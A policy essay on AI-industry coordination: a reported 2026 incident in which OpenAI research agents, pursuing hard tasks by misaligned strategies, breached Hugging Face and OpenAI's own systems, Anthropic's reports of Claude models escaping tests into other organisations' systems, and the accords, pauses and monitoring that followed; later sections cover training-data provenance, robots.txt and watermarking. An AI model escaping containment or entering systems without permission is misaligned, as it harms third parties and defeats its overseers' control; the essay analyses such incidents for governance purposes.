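The 2023 security promises were mainly about preventing people from stealing model weights. None of the 30 questions in the compliance study covers whether a company can stop its own models from attacking someone else.

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. The AI agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

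OpenAI at first considered the Hugging Face incident mainly a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't want, to solve hard tasks. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible, so safety rules that apply only before a public release would have come too late.

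Some evidence suggests that haste played a part. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. The racing models predict this behavior, but the emails behind the report don't establish that fear of a rival was the reason. OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident.

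*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. By November, the company was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also restricted internet access after learning that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

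OpenAI's repairs protect outsiders only from OpenAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its other title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its terms fit on one page. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

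- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and oversees the repairs.

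Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord covered what models do to other people's systems and applied during training as well as after release. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which raises questions of competition law.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for misleading the public.

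The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and both Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". But Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Outside opinion was similarly divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation but said it left questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Which view is right depends partly on whether the labs are in an assurance game, where honest audits might be enough, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they would also need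 penalties. Companies can keep their audit results private, so anyone scoring compliance with the accord will have the same difficulty that Wang and colleagues had with the 2023 commitments.

Six weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers commit to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers, researchers and developers also commit to share information and set up early warning systems. Developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that a reluctant company could easily use to avoid it.

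The main problem is that four of the six companies in the White House accord (Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) did not sign this document. Neither did the US government. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which was the victim in July. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed both documents, have therefore made promises about shutdown and incident reporting that some of their closest rivals have not.

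### Pausing alone

Two labs have also slowed down on their own. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged, according to Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

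This shows that a lab will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, at least after an embarrassing failure. How much OpenAI gave up is less clear. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing training can free computing power for paying customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than a lab usually would. The company's other business also continued, and four days after the announcement it launched a large range of products for more autonomous AI.

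Anthropic's restraint was more deliberate. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

Delaying the training run by six weeks probably has a tiny effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The effect can be this small because the company's researchers keep working during the delay, and the training run can then use whatever they have discovered.

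A less conspicuous part of the announcement could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff period, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effects add up because the wait applies to every new model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would raise the estimated delays to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. All these figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

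Amodei believes such gestures influence rivals, mainly through hiring. Recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is an interested party's impression, and the essay names no examples.

The spread of outside evaluators is easier to check. Anthropic committed on its own to let evaluators work inside the company, and the White House accord later called for independent assessment across the industry. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four outside organisations that began in November 2026. The timing fits Amodei's theory, although OpenAI also had to answer for the Hugging Face incident. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than falling months behind.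 For pacing, OpenAI wants the labs to act collectively and governments to change the labs' incentives.

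## Why is the origin of training data so poorly recorded and so often ignored?

None of the eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 required them to say what data they had trained on. Labs have since published safety frameworks and let outsiders evaluate their models, but many still reveal little about where their training data comes from. As a result, data producers often can't tell whether a model was trained on their work, which makes it hard for them to object or ask for payment.

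### What a provenance record holds

The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large US companies, has designed one scheme for recording data provenance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, experts from 19 companies, including Deloitte, IBM and Nielsen, proposed eight standards, each covering one kind of information. The table applies them to an invented dataset of posts from a cooking forum.

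| Standard | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Lineage | A 2023 copy of the forum, minus duplicates and spam |
| Source | The company that runs the forum |
| Legal rights | Free for non-commercial use, with credit to the forum |
| Privacy and protection | Includes usernames but no email addresses |
| Generation date | 2011 to 2023 |
| Data type | English text |
| Generation method | Human writing, copied by a web crawler |
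| Intended use and restrictions | Research on chatbots; no commercial products |

Anyone who filters the dataset or merges it with another should add that change to its lineage, so that the next user can trace the posts back through every version. OASIS, a standards body, wants to make the scheme a universal norm and reports that Hugging Face already includes it in the model cards that describe models on its site. But even a complete record doesn't prove that the forum's members consented, because it may show only a licence that the forum had the right to grant without asking them.

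### Who pays for good records

A company can benefit from keeping records for its own use. IBM, for example, tested the Alliance's standards to see if they could speed up its internal process for clearing data. A developer that knows its sources can also keep test questions out of a model's training data, where they would inflate the model's score.

Developers are reluctant to publish records of where their training data came from, which *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes to the effort of crediting so many sources and to growing scrutiny over copyright. If only one lab publishes its sources, it also shows its rivals which data to collect. A rule that all labs followed would remove that disadvantage but not the lawsuits and licence fees, so the labs may be in the deadlock described earlier.

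Dataset makers have little reason to record where their data came from. Academic organisations helped create 69 percent of the datasets that Mahari and colleagues examined. Time spent documenting a free dataset earns its makers no money, and most of the benefit goes to whoever uses it. Other people then combine and repackage the datasets, often losing track of the original sources. The project's volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to recover those sources.

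### Licences that went missing

Mahari and colleagues audited 44 widely used collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that can teach a model to follow instructions, for example. The auditors looked for licences that the datasets' makers had given to the data itself, not just to the accompanying code. They then compared these with the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three websites where developers find datasets.

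The websites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to about 30 percent, so most of the missing licences existed but weren't listed on the page where a developer would look.

Hugging Face listed 462 of the audited datasets as open to commercial use, but the auditors confirmed a commercial licence for only 176 of them. They found no licence for the data in 164 cases and a ban on commercial use in the other 122. A company that relied on these listings would also have missed 680 datasets that it was free to use. Mahari and colleagues suggest that many errors arose because contributors mistook code licences for data licences.

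The three sites described licences too permissively in 16 to 29 percent of cases by a broader measure in the paper, which includes datasets for which a site listed no licence but the auditors found a restrictive one. Sites described a restricted dataset as open to commercial use much less often, in about 7 percent of cases on Hugging Face, 3 percent on GitHub and under 1 percent on Papers with Code.

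Poor records can put careful developers at a disadvantage. A company that uses only datasets with a clear licence gives up most of the supply, which less careful rivals still use. Mahari and colleagues argue that developers can often treat a dataset with no licence as free of conditions, but this depends on the country and on how much legal risk a company will accept.

The audit covers only fine-tuning data, and it is three years old. There were already signs of improvement then, as only 12 percent of the datasets from 2023 lacked a licence, compared with 50 to 80 percent of those from before 2022. But licences had also become stricter, with 61 percent of new datasets in 2023 barring commercial use, up from an average of about 20 percent in earlier years. This count includes datasets built from the output of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to develop competing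 models. Whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the output themselves is disputed.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

Models learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining, largely from web pages. Site owners usually refuse copying through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that copy web pages) that may visit and the pages they may see. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied how these files had changed on about 14,000 sites whose text appears in three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined nearly 4,000 of the largest sources with 10,000 sites chosen at random, and the study used monthly copies from an internet archive going back to 2016.

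A site's text counted as restricted if the site completely blocked a crawler run by at least one of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and two non-profit web archives. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of all the text in the collections rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent within a year. The share was highest for news sites, at nearly 45 percent of the text from the largest ones.

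The bans affected some developers much more than others. Among C4's largest sources, they closed 25.9 percent of the text to OpenAI, 13.3 percent to Anthropic, 9.8 percent to Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent to Meta. Most of the text closed to OpenAI was therefore still open to some of its rivals. The bans rose sharply directly after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI crawlers that site owners could block. A developer that identifies its crawler makes the crawler easier to block, so it can lose access to data that a less well-known or less open rival can still collect.

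Site owners didn't always express their wishes consistently. About 45 percent of C4's text came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling, and those terms often conflicted with the site's own robots.txt file. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, though a site may be able to enforce them in court.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that bans would keep spreading. Later research found that they did, but more slowly after the initial surge, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how startups' websites treat these crawlers. A small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers, presumably because they want chatbots to mention them.

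That wish for visibility discourages sites from blocking crawlers on their own. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults. People clicked an ordinary search result after 15 percent of searches without an AI summary, but after only 8 percent of searches with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1 percent of the time. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. But even if they did, a site that blocked the crawler behind them would lose its chance at the few clicks on cited sources without winning back the missing clicks on ordinary results, because the summary could draw on other sites.

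Some companies use separate crawlers for search and AI training, so a site can sometimes refuse training and still appear in search results. Many owners seem to make this distinction, since bans on Google's ordinary search crawler covered only 1 percent of the text from C4's largest sources. But according to *terms.txt*, the internet services company Cloudflare says a small site must either allow AI training or lose discoverability. A small site that believes this has a strong reason to allow training, especially if its competitors do.

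### Do AI crawlers obey?

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested how many comply by changing the file on a busy university website in early 2025. For the first two weeks, the rule was to wait 30 seconds between pages. For the next two, the file permitted most crawlers to visit only one folder, and for the last two it prohibited them from visiting any of the site. The last two rules exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

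The table shows the share of requests that complied with each ban. When the ban covered the whole site, a crawler was allowed to request only robots.txt, so a score of 100 percent means it requested nothing else.

| Crawler | Company | Promised to obey? | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
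| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

A company's promise to comply was a fairly good predictor of whether its crawler obeyed the complete ban, with Applebot the clear exception. OpenAI's crawlers obeyed that ban but mostly ignored the partial one. They may have been using an old copy of robots.txt, since many crawlers rarely check it for changes. Fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked at least once a week.

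These results come from only one website, and the names in its logs weren't always reliable, so some of the visits that broke the rules may have come from impostors using a well-known crawler's name. The named crawlers are also the easiest to hold to account. Headless browsers, which load pages without displaying them and often hide who is collecting the data, complied with the complete ban only 1 percent of the time.

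Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of licences, complains of "no respect" for tools such as robots.txt in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission. The complaint is too sweeping for Anthropic's and Amazon's crawlers, at least in this test, but it fairly describes some others. A developer that obeys these tools also gives up text that a rival can still collect by ignoring them, so it is in much the same position as the lone adopter in the two-lab example.

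### Opt-out signals without agreement

Even if every crawler obeyed it, robots.txt would be a poor way to express consent. Its basic rules, which date from 1994, apply to named crawlers rather than to purposes, so a site owner has to keep track of which company uses which crawler for what. It also covers only the owner's site, so a novelist can't use it to protect a chapter that someone has posted elsewhere. It has no effect on copies that developers have already made.

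Newer opt-out signals let publishers state what a crawler may do with a page. Cloudflare has created an extra line for robots.txt where a site can set separate preferences for search, training and "AI input", which includes using a page to answer a question. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on a common vocabulary for such preferences.

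In its notes on the group's work, the IETF stresses that the group isn't creating any means of technical enforcement. To make progress, the editors also removed disputed terms about search and AI output, leaving out the question of whether a site can refuse AI summaries while staying in search results. That question may matter more to a publisher than training does. The group's status page, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, gave August 2026 as the target for its two main documents, but the draft on how to attach preferences to web content had expired. That month Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new draft of the other document, *AI Preference Vocabulary*, with a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

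European law gives opt-outs more force. It allows developers to copy publicly available work for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the owner has objected in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers to identify and respect these objections. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to follow robots.txt and other widely adopted signals generally agreed on in EU-level discussions.

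The parties haven't agreed on what those other signals should be. *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from a technology industry group, reports that the Commission explored seven options, but participants disagreed at a first workshop in June 2026 and the Commission postponed the second. The article opposes signals embedded in individual files because people can alter them, websites routinely strip them out, and they don't reliably show who owns the work. It recommends improving existing standards through bodies such as the IETF instead. Creative Commons proposes an EU register of opt-outs, which websites couldn't strip out, but the register would need some way to match a work to its entry.

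AI developers and data producers both say they want a standard, but each group prefers one that puts more of the work on the other. Robots.txt takes developers little work to follow, while a signal attached to each work would protect creators whose work appears on sites they don't control. Developers benefit more from delay because, until a standard is agreed, the signal they have most clearly promised to obey is robots.txt.

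### Laws that require disclosure

A legal duty can end a deadlock because labs must disclose whether or not they would choose to. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template covers public and private datasets, text from websites, users' data and AI-generated data, as well as how the developer dealt with opt-outs and illegal content. It doesn't require a list of every document.

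The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025 for new models, but the EU could not enforce it for another year, and older models have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026 for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major developers had released updated models. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The search may have missed others, because the law doesn't specify a single place to publish them.

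The researchers scored the five documents against up to 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, got 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document got 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft answered one question about training data by saying that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. Bria AI, another of the five, had trained its model only on licensed data and so had little to disclose. The large labs, which risk more lawsuits, had not yet shown that they would fill in the form properly.

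If the labs had only been waiting for assurance that their rivals would disclose too, the common deadline should have helped. Their silence five months later fits a deadlock better, but it could have a more innocent explanation. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

The EU began using its new powers on August 24, 2026, when its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies can face fines for ignoring repeated requests or for breaking the rules themselves.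 Many developers had published little or no information before the requests, which will test whether the threat of a fine leads to more disclosure than the duty alone did.

California's law AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI for public use in the state must describe their training data on their websites, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. They must update the description whenever they substantially modify a system. The law's stated aim is to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

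California's AB 2013 asks developers only for "high-level" information about their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines that term nor provides a compliance mechanism. A developer could therefore write that it used "publicly available web data" and argue that it had complied. A photographer or a newspaper would learn almost nothing from this about whether the model was trained on their work.

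### How developers defend their silence

One defence is trade secrecy. The choice and mixture of data help make one model better than another, so a detailed list could help rivals catch up. The EU's form tries to allow for this, but California's law has no exemption for trade secrets, which the law firm Perkins Coie calls unusual. The argument is convincing for specially commissioned data and for the proportions in which a lab mixes its sources, but weaker for the names of large public websites, which any rival can also crawl.

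Developers also point to the effort of tracing so much material. Dolma alone draws on about 45 million web domains, and spending one minute checking the ownership of each would take around 380 years of full-time work. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues that having to license every item would be a major barrier to AI development. Biga prefers standardised opt-outs and notes that copyright would still apply to what a model produces.

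The cost is a good argument against identifying every owner, but not against keeping basic records. A crawler already has a page's address when it copies the page, and could automatically save the date and the site's robots.txt file. Reconstructing this history later is expensive, and Perkins Coie warns that California's law may require companies that kept poor records to do so.

In the United States, developers argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. If they are right, they don't need permission and have less reason to record whether they had it. But how they obtained their copies can still matter. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The risk of such a case gives labs with doubtful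 sources a reason not to keep records, even though records can help a lab defend itself if it obtained its data lawfully.

Poor records also make it harder for data producers to bring a case. A publisher can look for its articles in a chatbot's answers, but usually only the developer can know what went into the training data. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court considered a claim by a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, against Google. The adviser's non-binding opinion, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), found that training involves copying protected works but causes their owners no unreasonable harm. Szpunar also considered the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The questions about the Gemini chatbot's answers could go ahead, because the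 chatbot had presumably used the articles to produce them.

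## Why would a developer mark what its models produce?

Developers have been much more willing to mark their models' outputs than to document what goes into them. Google counts more than 180 billion items with its SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). But the leading labs marked images well before text, partly for commercial reasons.

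### How a watermark works

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. In text, it uses places where several words would do equally well. Suppose a model has written "The soup was hot and" and could continue with "salty" or "spicy". Normally, a random number determines the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check how many words match.

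In a simplified example, a passage contains 100 choices between two equally likely words. Marked text matches the key all 100 times, and human writing about 50 times. If someone rewrites half the passage, about 75 choices still match, a level human writing would reach in fewer than one in a million passages. With only ten choices, the same rewriting leaves seven or eight matches, and human writing reaches eight or more about 5 percent of the time. Short passages are therefore hard to check. So are facts, sums and computer code, because they leave the model few free choices.

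Real detection rates are much lower than the illustration suggests. OpenAI tested its own text watermark, textGrain, in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake. The detector found the mark in 69 percent of Spanish passages, the highest rate, and 42 percent of Romanian passages, the lowest. OpenAI can strengthen the mark in languages where detection is weak, but translating or thoroughly paraphrasing a passage can still make the mark undetectable.

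*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how SynthID uses two neural networks to watermark pictures. The encoder makes invisible changes to a finished picture, and the decoder looks for them. Because the encoder doesn't depend on how the picture was made, Google can offer it to other companies. Stronger changes survive more cropping and compression but are more likely to spoil the picture. The researchers compared SynthID with other watermarks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a platform that scanned a billion human-made pictures would wrongly flag about a million of them.

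### How signed metadata works

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The generator records which tool made the file and when, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a private key. A reader's software then recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the signature belongs to a trusted issuer. Verification fails if the content or the record has been changed.

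The metadata is easy to remove, though, and people often lose it by accident, for instance by taking a screenshot. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its credentials when downloaded with the site's button, but lost them when saved with a right-click and "Save as". OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark on its images because the metadata gives more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

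The two marks also differ in who can read them. Any compatible program can read Content Credentials, but a watermark needs a detector that has the right key or decoder. Opening the detector to everyone makes the watermark more useful, but it also lets an attacker alter a picture repeatedly until the detector misses the mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries as one defence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google opened its detector to the public in October 2026 but barred bulk queries. Such a limit makes the detector safer but less useful to a website that wants to check every upload.

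### The risk of going first

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it used one. Nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users would use the product less if it had a watermark, according to an internal report described in The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*. Yet in a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Willison (2024). The watermark would have helped teachers and readers but lost OpenAI some of its customers.

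The tool had been ready for about a year by August 2024, according to a passage from the same article quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. OpenAI's public reasons for holding the tool back were partly technical, such as that people could defeat the mark with translation software. That was a real weakness, and people who say in a survey that they would use a product less don't always do so. But a firm that feared losing even a tenth of its users would have had good reason to wait for its rivals.

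A threshold example with invented numbers shows how this waiting can end. Ten firms of equal size make image generators. Marking costs each firm 11, including engineering and lost customers. A firm that marks gains 2 for every firm that marks, itself included, because newspapers and advertisers pay more for marked pictures as more firms use the system. If platforms show only half the marks, the gain halves.

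| Other firms that mark | Net gain from marking, if platforms show every mark | Net gain from marking, if platforms show half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | −10 |
| 4 | −1 | −6 |
| 5 | +1 | −5 |
| 9 | +9 | −1 |

If platforms show every mark, a firm does better by marking its output when it expects at least five others to do the same, and otherwise does better by waiting. It is stable for no firm to mark and also for all ten to mark, so six firms that started together could bring in the other four.

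If platforms show only half the marks, marking isn't worthwhile for a firm however many others do it, and firms would stop marking even if all of them had started. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for not marking would prevent that. But a firm that expected to be the only one marking would find it worthwhile only if the penalty were more than 10. A law with a common starting date can therefore work with modest fines, provided that firms expect one another to comply.

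Generators that never mark their output are a separate problem. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that many open-source models still produce unmarked content. If half of all pictures online are AI-made, as in the earlier case, and a fifth of those come from tools that never mark, an unmarked picture has a 17 percent chance of being AI-made. If half the marks on the rest are also lost, the chance is 38 percent. Someone who wants to deceive will also choose a tool that doesn't mark, so a missing mark is least reassuring when deception is the concern.

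Camera makers and news organisations can avoid part of this problem by signing genuine photographs. A valid signature from a camera is evidence of where a picture came from, whatever AI developers do.

### Do platforms show the marks?

Adoption among developers of generative models has grown quickly. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI among Google's partners for SynthID. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that the public detector covered only four companies at launch, with Apple's models due "soon".

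*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, checked files from a range of generators. Images from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway all carried C2PA metadata, but only those from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway also carried a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checking tool recognised the OpenAI image but not the Runway one, so a reader may need two detectors even when two firms use the same watermark.

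Platforms have been less reliable than generators. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that said they looked for embedded signals, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. But according to the AI Incident Database, when The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight major platforms, all eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description hidden from view.

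Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169, or 33 percent. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

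Some labelling failures began with the generator. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its website meta.ai, although it sat on the C2PA's steering committee. By contrast, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Labelling can evidently work when a generator and a platform support the same mark, as one would expect of a network good.

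Platforms also have to worry about mislabeling human-made work as AI-generated, which can harm the artist. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a label.

### Does polluted training data give labs a reason to mark?

Unmarked output can also harm the labs themselves, because crawlers collect it from the web for later training sets. In 2024 Shumailov and co-authors drew wide attention to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on AI output gradually lose information about the real data. Rare information tends to disappear first. If one document in 100 mentions a custom, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass it on.

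Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this result depends on discarding the real data. When they instead added each generation's output to the earlier data, the models no longer collapsed.

Suppose, for example, that a developer estimates people's average height from a sample of real people, and that each later generation draws an equally large sample from the previous generation's model. If each new sample replaces the old one, every generation adds a new sampling error to the errors it inherits. If the samples accumulate, the tenth sample is a tenth of the data, so its error adds a tenth as much to the estimate's error and a hundredth as much to the expected squared error. The table gives the expected squared error after ten generations, with the first generation's error set to 1.

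| Data used by the tenth generation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the latest AI-made sample | 10 |
| The original real sample and nine AI-made ones | 1.55 |
| Only the original real sample | 1 |
| Ten real samples | 0.1 |

With accumulated data, the error never exceeds 1.65 no matter how many generations follow, but it is still higher than if the developer had ignored the AI-made samples. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites the same drawback in other models, where accumulating too much synthetic data can give worse results than using real data alone. It also cites evidence that mixing real data with the latest model's output avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews research in which a regular supply of new real data prevents collapse.

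These results suggest that a sudden collapse is unlikely, since labs can keep their old data and still acquire new human work. A mark could still help developers recognise AI output and remove it or give it less weight, which in the height example would reduce the error from 1.55 to 1. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark decoders to run on much of the content shared online, including when training data is created.

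Cleaner training data is probably too small and too widely shared a benefit to make a lab mark its output publicly. If a lab produces a tenth of the AI text online, its mark helps filter out only that tenth, and rivals that can read the mark benefit as much as it does. A lab that wants to filter out its own text can use a watermark that only it can read, without helping rivals. Developers' behaviour is consistent with this. OpenAI withheld its text watermark even after the warnings about model collapse, and both OpenAI and Anthropic give the EU's AI Act, not cleaner training data, as their reason for watermarking text now.

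### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. People and organisations that use these systems must also disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A company that doesn't sign the code must show that its own measures are just as good.

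California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European duty. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes its first stage, and the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* adds duties for platforms. The table shows what the European and California rules require of generators and what comes next.

| | EU AI Act and code | California |
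|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 |
| Who must mark | Providers of generative AI systems | Generators with more than one million monthly users |
| Content | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Marks | Usually signed metadata and a watermark; no watermark on text under 200 tokens (about 150 English words) | A hidden disclosure, and the option of a visible one |
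| Detector | Free in most cases | Free |
| Next stage | Detectors must work together by February 2, 2027 | Large platforms must detect provenance data from January 1, 2027 |

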